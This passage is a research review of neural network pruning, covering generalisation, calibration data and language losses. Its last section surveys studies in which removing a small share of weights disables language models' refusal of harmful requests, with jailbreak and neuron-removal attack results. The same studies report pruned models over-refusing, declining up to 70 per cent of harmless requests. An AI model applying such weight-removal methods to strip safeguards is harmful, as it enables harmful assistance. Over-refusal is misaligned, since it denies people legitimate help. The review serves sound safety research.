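where $\Delta W$ is the change to the weights and $x$ is the layer's input. Of the three pruning scores, SparseGPT's comes closest to measuring this quantity, so the theory predicts that SparseGPT should do best. It did beat magnitude pruning, but Wanda did better still in every row of the table.

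Pruning did the most damage in the middle layers on this test, but not on every other test. In a test of whether switching off one concept's features leaves other concepts unaffected, magnitude pruning cut the score by 79 per cent in the middle layers and 83 per cent in the late ones. Yet $\varepsilon^2$ was lowest in the middle layers, which suggests that much of the damage there comes from pruning earlier layers.

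Gupte and colleagues tried a pruning schedule that protects the early layers. It removes 20 per cent of the weights in the earliest layers, rising to 60 per cent by the middle layers and staying there, for an average of 50 per cent. Replacing uniform sparsity with this schedule lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. They call this result preliminary, and the perplexities are still very high. Huang and colleagues' rule, which also prunes later layers more, gave a similar benefit on LLaMA2-7B.

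A fixed autoencoder can fail because the pruned model represents the same information in a slightly different direction. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* avoids this by training new autoencoders on the pruned models and matching their features to the original ones. Using this matching, it finds that rare features survive better than common ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, with half the weights removed by Wanda, 91 per cent of the rarest fifth of features had a close match, compared with 23 per cent of the most common fifth. The paper's explanation is that common features rely on weights that many features share, so pruning is more likely to disrupt them.

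A simpler explanation may be that rarely active features match mainly because they get few updates during training and so stay near their starting values. Autoencoders for the original and lightly pruned models shared 50 to 80 per cent of their features, but they appear to have started from the same values. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values shared fewer than 4 per cent. Comparing the original and pruned models using autoencoders with different starting values would test this explanation. Until then, these results are weak evidence that pruning spares rare knowledge.

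The same study switched off single features before and after removing 30 per cent of the weights with Wanda. In Gemma 3 1B, the average effect of switching off a feature on the model's predictions fell from 0.695 to 0.268, which the paper interprets as information spreading over more features. But pruning also raised perplexity from 64 to 822, and a model that badly damaged may respond less to any change. In Llama 3.2 1B, where perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9, the average effect increased slightly.

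### What recovery training restores

Shrestha and colleagues tested how much performance training could restore after whole layers were removed. They had each unpruned model answer a set of general instructions, then trained its pruned version on those answers. With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B recovered to about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only to 63 per cent on tests that require written answers. On the short arithmetic questions, average accuracy across three model families fell from 72.5 to 29 per cent after pruning, and training raised it to 51.1 per cent.

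General instructions may not be the best way to restore mathematics, so they also trained all the weights of the pruned models on GSM8K's own training problems, using solutions written by the unpruned models:

| Model | Unpruned | Pruned | Best after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |

Llama must have kept much of what it needs to solve word problems, even though its score of 0.9 per cent suggests that it had lost the ability entirely. It may have relearned particular steps, such as multiplication, from GSM8K's few thousand training problems, but those problems could not teach a network with random weights to read English and solve word problems.

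The remaining gap of 28 points may not be permanent, since longer or more varied training might close more of it. Shrestha and colleagues also examined Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers removed half the layers and then trained it on about 94 billion tokens. After further training on the original model's answers, it scored 23.9 per cent on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. This large amount of general training was evidently not enough, but Minitron's developers reported stronger results after additional stages of training on mathematics, code and instructions.

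Recovery without any change to the weights is much clearer evidence that a capability survived. The vector that Nguyen and colleagues add contains no solutions to the test problems, so whatever accuracy it restores must come from abilities the pruned model still had. An open-book prompt can also restore the right answer, but it supplies the missing fact, so it does not show that the model remembers it.

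When a pruned network needs training to recover a skill such as arithmetic, the speed of recovery is a better guide than the final score to whether the skill survived pruning. Almost any useful training text includes examples of arithmetic, so the network could be relearning it. As with the parity tasks, its speed should be compared with that of a network that has to learn the skill from scratch, ideally one of the same size and similar general ability.

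## What pruning does to generalisation

Generalisation is a model's performance on data not used to train it, prune it or calibrate the pruning. This data can be similar to the training data, such as more photographs of the same objects. It can also be a different kind of text, such as Lithuanian for a model pruned with English, or consist of rare and unusual examples. Pruning can improve performance on one of these kinds of data and harm it on another.

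Removing weights might improve generalisation because a smaller network has less capacity to memorise errors in its training data. Many pruning methods also retrain the network, which can improve it even if no weights are removed. But a rare pattern may depend on a few weights that most inputs barely use, and losing that pattern barely changes average scores. If 1 per cent of test examples are of a rare kind and accuracy on them falls from 80 to 30 per cent, overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point.

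### Training data with wrong labels

In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022), Jin, Carbin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of removing weights from that of extra training. Their pruning method trains an image classifier, then repeatedly removes the smallest 20 per cent of the remaining weights, resets the learning rate and retrains. After ten rounds, about 11 per cent of the weights remain, and the network has trained for roughly ten times as long as usual.

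In these experiments, some of the training images had random wrong labels. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, pruning to the best sparsity reduced test error by 5.2 points with 15 per cent of the labels wrong, 16.1 points with 30 per cent and 34.6 points with 60 per cent. The pruned network beat the unpruned one in 11 of 13 combinations of network, dataset and noise level, and matched it in the other two.

The pruned networks did better because they fitted fewer of the wrong labels. The unpruned VGG-16 learned the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones, with a training loss only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on them. At the best sparsity, the difference was 1.38 to 2.97.

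Jin and colleagues then tested the effects of extra training and smaller size separately. One control went through the full training schedule without removing any weights, and the other used narrower networks trained for the normal time. The table lists each control's test error minus the pruned network's, in points, when some labels were wrong. A negative number means pruning did worse.

| Network | Extra training, no weights removed | Narrower network, normal training |
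|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0 to 2.6 | −4 to 0.4 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.4 to 14.5 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 3.6 to 34.2 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| ResNet-32 | 0 to 4.8 | 0 to 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

Most of the protection against wrong labels therefore comes from having fewer weights. But when no label noise was added, extra training alone matched or beat pruning, and the narrower networks did worse than pruning on four of five benchmarks.

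Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably*, found a theoretical limit to the benefit of pruning before training. Up to a threshold, the guarantee on test performance improves as a larger share of weights is removed. At some much larger share, the network can still fit its training data by memorising noise, but it does no better than guessing on new data.

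### When moderate pruning makes overfitting worse

Light pruning can make a network generalise worse than no pruning. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with 20 to 80 per cent of the labels wrong and pruned them in small steps. As sparsity rose, test accuracy typically fell, then recovered and improved, and finally collapsed. During the initial fall, the networks could still fit nearly all their training labels, including the wrong ones. The same pattern appeared when the team removed weights at random and when they changed the retraining method.

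This qualifies the earlier result but doesn't contradict it, because Jin and colleagues mainly report the sparsity with the lowest validation error, which would not fall in the dip. *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (2023) notes that a related effect, in which accuracy dips and recovers as networks get larger, can occur on CIFAR-100 even without added label noise.

He et al. also restored the deleted weights with values of zero and continued training at a low learning rate. The networks that had been highly sparse soon overfitted badly again. Pruning had evidently protected them from overfitting only while the weights were missing, and had not led them to a solution that would still generalise well in the full network.

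### Which classes and images lose most

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each sparsity, pruning by magnitude during training. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall average. They also counted how many of the 50,000 test images had a change in the 30 networks' most common prediction.

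| Sparsity | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated. The evidence is weak at 30 per cent sparsity, because about 50 classes would appear significant by chance at the 5 per cent level. Some of the changed predictions may also be ordinary variation between sets of networks. Just storing the weights as 16-bit numbers changed 2,019 predictions, although accuracy changed by only 0.03 points. The effects at 70 and 90 per cent sparsity are much too large for either explanation.

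Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of images, some of which were classified differently after pruning. Those images more often had a wrong or inadequate label (20 per cent, against 9 per cent of the others), showed several objects (59 against 40) or required a fine distinction, such as that between two kinds of crab (44 against 9). Unpruned networks classified only 39.8 per cent of the affected images correctly. Pruning therefore had most effect on images that were already difficult, and some of the apparent errors were counted as errors only because the label was bad.

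Pruning also reduced accuracy more under unusual conditions. At 90 per cent sparsity, the pruned networks' accuracy was 40 per cent lower than the unpruned networks' on images with one kind of camera noise, and 8 per cent lower on images with altered brightness. These differences are relative, so an accuracy of 50 per cent would fall to 30 per cent in the first case.

Jin and colleagues object that such losses appear only at fairly high sparsity, and that they come from small networks in general rather than from pruning. Their narrower networks had similar uneven effects on training examples. This changes the explanation, but replacing a large network with a heavily pruned one still brings the losses.

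Later work found the same unevenness in text classifiers. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to prune BERT (an early transformer) and an older kind of network. In one test, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. With the method that generally preserved accuracy best, BERT's most common prediction changed on 3 per cent of examples at 20 per cent sparsity and 13 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity. The affected texts were longer and used harder words. They came from both common and rare classes, except the most common ones, so class rarity does not explain why these examples are affected.

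Tropeano and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much more on these examples than on the whole test set. Part of this difference comes from how they selected the examples, since they chose ones on which the predictions had changed. Selecting the examples with one set of networks and measuring accuracy with another would give a fairer estimate.

Evening out the losses is difficult. *Balancing Act* (2023) introduces a training method that reliably limits the differences between groups on the training data, but this method and the others it was compared with can fail to do so on unseen data.

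### A speech recogniser that improved without retraining

Irigoyen, Söhler and Kirkedal (2025), in *Pruning as Regularization*, report gains from pruning with no training afterwards. They used Whisper-small, a speech-recognition transformer with 244 million parameters. Its encoder processes the audio and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. They removed the smallest weights from one part of the model at a time and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. These are the results on the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech:

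| Part pruned | Sparsity of that part | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.64 |
| Decoder self-attention | 50% | 9.26 |
| Decoder self-attention | 60% | 10.21 |
| Last four encoder layers | 50% | 9.92 |
| Encoder self-attention | 50% | 13.06 |
| Decoder feed-forward blocks | 30% | 12.16 |
| Decoder feed-forward blocks | 40% | 52.63 |
| First four decoder layers | 50% | 79.14 |
| Whole model, one threshold | 40% | 61.32 |

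The damage depended far more on where the team removed weights than on how many it removed. By setting a separate sparsity for each part, the team removed 40.8 per cent of the whole model and kept the error rate at 11.84, almost the same as the original model's.

They appear to have chosen the best settings using this same test set, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. Results on two other datasets are more convincing because the team pruned the same weights for those tests. Pruning half the decoder's self-attention lowered the error rate from 20.99 to 18.45 per cent on Common Voice, which contains recordings by volunteers with many accents, and from 6.43 to 5.79 per cent on TED talks.

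Irigoyen and colleagues interpret the improvement as regularisation, meaning that the deleted weights had overfitted the training data. If so, the pruned model should do worse on its training audio while doing better on new audio, but they did not test this. Alternatively, the original model may sometimes have repeated itself or written words that nobody had said. A few such transcripts can add many errors, and pruning the decoder might have made them rarer. Counting extra words separately would help distinguish these explanations. The detailed results cover only one model and one language, English, and in pilot runs on other speech models, different parts were sensitive.

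### Calibration data and other kinds of text

Pruning methods that use calibration data can discard a weight because the sample rarely needs it. Suppose one input to a matrix has size 10 but is active on only one token in 10,000, while another has size 1 on every token. Over $n$ calibration tokens, their norms are

$$10\sqrt{n/10{,}000} = 0.1\sqrt n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt n .$$

Wanda therefore gives a weight on the rare input a tenth of the score of an equal weight on the common one, even though the weight on the rare input has ten times the effect when its input is active. If the sample never activates the rare input, that weight's score is zero.

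*On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023) was the first extensive study of this choice in language models, and found that it can substantially affect their performance. More recent work shows that averages can hide much of the effect. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60 per cent sparsity with SparseGPT, using 128 sequences from different sources. The table gives the percentage of the original model's score that remained in each area:

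| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| MetaMath (mathematics problems) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Equal mixture of four areas | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

The source of the calibration sample made little difference on commonsense tests. With SparseGPT, the mixture's average lead over C4 grew from 4.6 points at 30 per cent sparsity to 18.8 at 60 per cent. With Wanda, the lead at 60 per cent was only 3.8 points, probably because SparseGPT also uses the sample to adjust the surviving weights. The mixture includes training problems from some of the tested benchmarks, which gives it an advantage, but Xu and colleagues report that it also did better on separate benchmarks.

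Structured pruning has the same weakness. *GPrune-LLM* reports results for LLaMA2-7B after an existing method, FLAP, removed half of the model. When FLAP was calibrated on WikiText-2, perplexity was 42.8 on WikiText-2 and 152.5 on the Penn Treebank. When it was calibrated on the Penn Treebank, the figures were 63.9 and 119.6 respectively. Calibrating on a narrow sample can also harm performance in related subjects. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), reasoning models calibrated on mathematical reasoning scored 2.2 per cent lower on a test of several sciences than those calibrated on ordinary pretraining text.

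### Losses in other languages

The largest differences are between languages. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) removed a quarter of the experts from four recent models. They scored each expert by how strongly the model uses it and how large its output is, averaged over the calibration tokens that reach it. With English calibration, reading comprehension fell by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. The most extreme case was Qwen3-30B, which fell from 94.3 to 93.3 per cent in English and from 89.9 to 22.3 per cent in Lithuanian, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

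Calibrating in Lithuanian prevented most of this loss and never significantly reduced English comprehension, though it made English text prediction slightly worse. The benefit was even larger when the Lithuanian and English samples were translations of the same parliamentary debates, so the content of the sample was not the cause. A more likely reason is that Lithuanian depends on fewer experts. In the last layers, eight experts received 55 to 72 per cent of the Lithuanian selections, compared with 19 to 39 per cent of the English ones, and English calibration removed some of those eight. Restoring the removed experts one at a time would test this explanation directly.

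Rasymas and Kvedaras note that earlier studies of widely used languages largely found that English calibration transfers well, so the problem may be worst for languages with little training text. Even with Lithuanian calibration, removing half the experts lowered three of the models' Lithuanian scores by 6 to 15 points and caused the fourth model to collapse.

Dense models have similar problems. In *M-Wanda*, Choenni and Titov (2025) calibrated Wanda on 15 languages and found that perplexity rose sharply between 45 and 50 per cent sparsity, especially in less well represented languages. At 50 per cent, Llama3-8B did no better on their tasks than the unpruned 3B model. They then changed Wanda's pruning score to protect weights whose inputs differ between languages. On 15 languages outside the calibration sample, this lowered average perplexity from 20.09 to 18.98.

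A pruned model may still be able to produce some of the answers it seems to have lost. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half of Qwen3-8B's weights with Wanda, which lowered accuracy on open questions by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. On a smaller set of questions in several languages, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent when the model always chose the most likely token. But when the model was sampled ten times per question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer only fell from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent. Giving the model a single worked example also reduced the Swahili loss from 23.5 points to 5.5. Sampling rarely recovered the missing answers in Bengali and Telugu, however, so pruning may have done more damage to the model's abilities in those languages.

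### Comparison with equal extra training

Pruning helps image classifiers generalise better than the same extra training without pruning, but only when labels are noisy. Even with noisy labels, Jin and colleagues found this benefit in just 9 of 13 cases.

The evidence for language models does not include the same test. Pruned models sometimes beat the original. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), MMLU accuracy rose from 56.3 to 61.7 per cent after pruning with C4 as the calibration text. But a higher score on one benchmark could come from answering in the expected form more often. DReSS kept perplexity fairly low on several text collections, but it also lacked a comparison with an unpruned model given equal training.

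*Small LLMs* comes closer, but its control is a smaller model trained from scratch. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of its parameters and trained the rest on 50 billion more. The controls were the same size as the pruned models and were trained on all 250 billion tokens. Removing single weights with Wanda gave a mean accuracy of 68.1 per cent, compared with 67.2 for its control, while removing whole layers gave 64.4, compared with 66.2. Pruning can therefore be a good way to make a small model, but this does not mean that the pruned model is better than the original.

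*The Journey Matters* (2025) gives a further reason to doubt that sparsity itself improves language models. It compares models pruned during pretraining with dense models that had the same average parameter count over training and were trained on the same number of tokens. The final losses were similar, so average parameter count predicted loss whether or not a model was pruned.

The speech recogniser is the clearest exception, because the pruned version did better on new recordings even though neither version had extra training. Briefly fine-tuning both on the same audio would show whether that advantage lasts.

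## What pruning does to refusal and other safety behaviour

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to decline harmful requests as part of alignment training. The text used to measure perplexity and the usual accuracy tests contain few such requests, so a pruned model could score well on both and still refuse less. Some researchers prune a model to make it cheaper to run and then check whether pruning has accidentally weakened refusal. Others remove weights only to learn which ones refusal or harmful answers depend on.

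### How researchers measure safety

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share that the model complies with, often for requests that include a jailbreak (a manipulation intended to get past refusal). Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python program, that the model declines. Toxicity is a classifier's rating of how insulting or hateful the output is, and bias covers unequal treatment of social groups. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with questions that invite common misconceptions.

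These measures can give very different results for a broken model. Suppose a pruned model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, gives useful harmful answers to 10 and produces gibberish for 30. Many studies count any answer without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a successful attack, which gives a success rate of 40 per cent. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scores answers from 0 to 1 by how much specific harmful help they contain, and would give an average of at most about 0.1. A toxicity classifier would probably rate the gibberish as safe.

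### The 3 per cent result

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that refusal can depend on few weights. They removed less than 3 per cent of the weights of Llama2-7B-chat, choosing ones that mattered for refusal but mattered little for general ability. Attack success rose from about zero to over 90 per cent, while mean accuracy on six zero-shot tests fell from 58 per cent but stayed above 50. Results for the 13B model were similar.

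Refusal also depends on weights outside that 3 per cent. When the team removed the weights most important for refusal, including those that general ability also needed, accuracy fell to about 35 per cent. Refusal and general ability therefore share many weights, which makes sense because a model has to interpret a request before it can classify it as harmful. The overlap was smaller in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices.

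Refusal can also fail without any change to the weights that matter most for it. Fine-tuning the 7B model on 50 ordinary instructions raised attack success to 91 per cent. Freezing the two-thirds of the weights most important for refusal lowered this only to 85 per cent.

The effect of pruning depends more on which weights are removed than on how many. Removing a random 10 per cent of weights reduced both accuracy and safety, but removing the weights least relevant to refusal slightly improved resistance to some attacks.

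### Light pruning can raise refusal

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, pruned three 7-billion-parameter chat models with Wanda, without retraining, and tested them on 225 harmful tasks combined with ten jailbreak prompts. At 20 per cent sparsity, Llama-2-chat's refusal rate was 8.5 per cent higher on average than before pruning, but at 30 per cent it was lower than before pruning. Vicuna also improved with light pruning. Mistral, which refused least to begin with, hardly changed.

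The pruning behind these figures was very light, because the team removed weights only from the attention matrices. In Llama-2-7B, these matrices hold about a third of each layer's weights, so pruning them to 20 per cent sparsity removes about 7 per cent of the layer's weights. Scores on other tests barely changed, with MMLU accuracy falling from 48.3 to 47.5 per cent and TruthfulQA staying between 45.0 and 45.8 at every sparsity tested.

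Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant or inadequate answers as successful attacks, so a failure to answer cannot explain the rise in refusals. They attribute the rise to regularisation. They found that the pruned model's attention was sharper and that the jailbreak text drew less of it away from the harmful request. This explanation is plausible, and light pruning of attention also helped the speech recogniser in the previous section. But the model may have become more likely to refuse any request. Testing it on harmless requests would show whether it had.

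Their evidence from an automated attack is weaker. The attack succeeded on four of ten requests against the unpruned Llama-2, none at 30 per cent sparsity and four again at 40 per cent. They call the result at 30 per cent statistically significant, but with only ten requests and no reduction at 40 per cent, it could easily be due to chance.

### Heavier pruning usually lowers refusal

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of two chat models, calibrating it either on ordinary instructions or on harmful requests followed by refusals. The table gives attack success, in per cent, for plain harmful requests and for the same requests with an adversarial suffix, which is text designed to prevent refusal.

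| Model | Pruning and calibration text | Plain request | With suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Unpruned | 16 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusals | 17 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 17 | 24 |
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude | 60 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | Unpruned | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusals | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, ordinary instructions | 4 | 13 |

Wanda pruning left refusal of plain requests almost unchanged but weakened refusal under attack. The weakening was smaller when the calibration text included refusals. Those refusals came from the same collection as the 100 test requests, which probably helped. Magnitude pruning looks far worse, but the test counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so broken output may account for part of its 60 per cent success rate.

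In every pruned model they examined, a single direction in the residual stream still controlled refusal, as it had before pruning, so the mechanism survived even where it worked less reliably. In most of the pruned models, this direction had moved to a different layer or token position, and they link this shift to the loss of safety. Llama-3 fits that explanation poorly, because when it was pruned with ordinary calibration text, the position did not change but the success rate of attacks with a suffix rose from 1 to 13 per cent.

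Removing whole layers does more damage. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed an eighth to a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66 to 97 per cent of unsafe requests before the layers were removed and 29 to 51 per cent afterwards.

Their combined safety score greatly understates this loss. It averages the refusal rate on unsafe requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, so a model that never refuses scores 0.5. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.83 to about 0.62, keeping 75 per cent of its original score but only 39 per cent of its margin above 0.5. The team also detected refusals by their wording, so gibberish counts as a failure to refuse an unsafe request and as compliance with a harmless one. The low refusal rates therefore do not measure how often the pruned models gave real help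 with unsafe requests.

### Toxicity and bias can move in opposite directions

A pruned model's measured toxicity can fall because its writing is getting worse. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tested a method that chooses which channels to remove for each batch of prompts. Toxicity in Llama-2-7B-chat rose from about 0.0075 to a peak of 0.044 at 20 per cent pruning, then declined with further pruning. They warn that the decline may reflect flatter, less coherent text rather than safer answers.

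*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that compression can reduce toxic output while worsening biased portrayals of social groups. Stronger compression also affected protected groups unequally, so an average over groups could hide harm to one group.

*Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adjusts the pruning rule to reduce bias by adding a bias term to SparseGPT's objective. Under a 1:4 semi-structured pattern, models pruned this way gave fewer unsafe responses than models pruned with plain SparseGPT. This held in three model families, both on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and on harmful requests. The comparison is between pruned models, so it does not show that either is as safe as the original.

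### Harmful answers depend on a distinct set of weights

Refusing a harmful request and being able to answer it are different abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* investigates the ability to answer in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, excluded weights that were important for ordinary instructions, and set the highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero. This removed between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the Llama model.

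Pruning made harmful answers much rarer on a separate set of requests. Under an attack that combines translation with role-play, Llama's StrongREJECT score fell from 0.238 to 0.001. Under one that fills the prompt with hundreds of examples of compliance, it fell only from 0.425 to 0.239, though both Qwen models dropped below 0.03. With refusal also disabled, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The removed weights therefore support the ability to give harmful answers, but much of that ability can remain without them.

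Removing weights identified from one kind of harmful request also affected other kinds of harmful output. For example, removing those identified from malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The weights identified for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

General ability declined a little. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 68 to 64 per cent for Llama and from 69 to 65 for Qwen2.5-14B. Instruction following fell most, partly because the pruned models had become too cautious. Llama refused 70.1 per cent of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3 per cent, while the Qwen models mostly apologised and then answered.

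According to the paper, the pruned models could still recognise harm and explain it. Refusals complicate this conclusion, because the pruned Qwen2.5-14B declined to answer 91 per cent of the time when asked only whether a request was harmful. When the team got past these refusals, both abilities were largely intact, but Llama called 32 per cent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 per cent.

Besides the earlier comparison with random weights of matching magnitude, two other controls support the claim that these weights are special. Removing the next-ranked weights instead reduced harmful answers less. Applying the same procedure to factual recall also weakened other abilities, so not every capability can be separated this way. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that pruning had left most of the underlying knowledge in place.

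No small group of layers accounts for the effect. In the Qwen models, removing the selected weights from only half of the layers did not reproduce it, whichever consecutive half was chosen.

### How alignment training changes these weights

The same study followed OLMo-3-7B, a model with public checkpoints, through its training. At each stage the team measured how far pruning could reduce harmful answers without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than five points. These are the reductions in per cent, under an attack that gets past ordinary refusals:

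| Latest training stage | Refusal left in place | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 72.8 |

After supervised fine-tuning, much of the reduction in harmful answers came from the model refusing more often, and the reduction was smaller when the model could not refuse. Once a model had been through preference optimisation, which trains it to favour one answer over another, pruning damaged the harmful answers themselves. The paper calls this "mechanistic compression", meaning that harmful answers come to depend on a smaller set of weights that other abilities need less. The term does not refer to the size of the weights.

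Alignment training is the most likely cause, but each later checkpoint has also had more training of every kind, which could also contribute. Instruction tuning alone does not seem to be enough, since the reduction with refusal disabled was only 12.2 per cent in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training. Model size matters too, as the team could not separate harmful answers from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

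### Protecting refusal during pruning

Patel and colleagues tried to stop efficiency pruning from damaging refusal. Their method compares a prompt's activations with stored activations from harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt's activations are more like the harmful ones, the method keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts and prunes others instead. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B.

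With 30 per cent of channels removed, the method at best raised refusal from 0.38 to 0.57, a relative gain of 50 per cent. The gain for Gemma was only 13 per cent. The pruned model's rate of wrongly accepting requests fell from 31.3 to 25.4 per cent for Llama and from 16.9 to 9.2 per cent for Qwen. The method prevents some of the damage but far from all of it. It also depends on recognising harmful prompts, so an unfamiliar kind of attack might not trigger the protection.

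### Removing weights linked to unsafe answers

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, use pruning to make models safer instead of smaller. They look for weights that are more active in a model's unsafe answers than in its safe ones, and remove about 3 per cent of all parameters in stages. A fast version of the search took 455 seconds on Mistral-7B. The table shows the results of a more thorough search, before and after pruning:

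| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.2 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7 → 3.8 | 21.0 → 41.0 | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2 → 4.3 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8 → 3.8 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| LLaVA (text and images) | 17.1 → 2.0 | 17.0 → 26.3 | 7.88 → 6.45 |

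After pruning, unsafe answers became rare in every model, but Mistral-7B refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Si and colleagues found that pruning increased refusals without making the model worse at recognising unsafe requests. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from greater caution. Some alternatives to pruning led to even more caution, such as a long safety prompt that eliminated Mistral-7B's unsafe answers but made it refuse 59.7 per cent of harmless requests.

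The team had to remove the weights in stages. When they pruned 3 per cent uniformly in a single pass, answer quality fell to 2.70, and 11.2 per cent of answers were still unsafe.

### Making refusal depend on more of the model

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to make refusal less dependent on a few neurons. They identify the neurons most involved in refusal and gradually switch them off while fine-tuning the model to prefer safe answers. The rest of the model has to learn to refuse without them. After training they switch the neurons back on, so the finished model is no smaller.

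Under an attack that removes neurons, the StrongREJECT scores of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-4B fell from 0.71–0.81 to 0.11–0.33 after the training. The scores are based on the most harmful answer to each request over five rounds. The average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak prompt also fell, for example from 48 to 18 per cent for Llama-3-8B, although the training included no such prompts.

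The side effects were small. Over-refusal stayed between 1 and 4 per cent, but the training data included other questions from the same over-refusal test. The largest losses on general benchmarks were 3.7 points on science questions and 3.2 on MMLU. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points, but the cause is unclear. Preference training alone might produce the rise, and the comparisons of different training methods do not include TruthfulQA scores.

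Those comparisons do include the kind of control that DReSS and TRSP lack. All the fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B below had the same amount of training data:

| Treatment | Score under the neuron-removal attack |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning with every neuron active | 0.52 |
| Random neurons switched off gradually | 0.50 |
| Refusal neurons switched off at the start | 0.38 |
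| Refusal neurons switched off gradually | 0.23 |

Extra training explains less than half of the improvement, and switching off random neurons adds almost nothing. The rest comes from switching off the neurons that refusal relied on. This is good evidence that other parameters can take over a function when training rewards that function and the original neurons are switched off. A gradual change worked better than a sudden one, as with growing regularisation in image classifiers.

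Dashtbani and Dmitrienko infer from refusal's resistance to attacks that it is more widely spread, but do not measure the spread directly. Tripling the number of rounds in the attack raised the scores to between 0.25 and 0.39, still well below those of the original models. The method is not designed to resist an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

### What a sparsity penalty might do to refusal

Training with a sparsity penalty on ordinary text does not reward a model for preserving refusal, or for preserving long division if the text contains none. By the earlier formula for an L2 penalty, with $\lambda = 0.5$, a weight keeps 67 per cent of its size if the loss on that text has a curvature of 1 with respect to it. A weight that matters only for refusal might have a curvature of 0.01 on Wikipedia articles, and would keep 2 per cent if training ran long enough.

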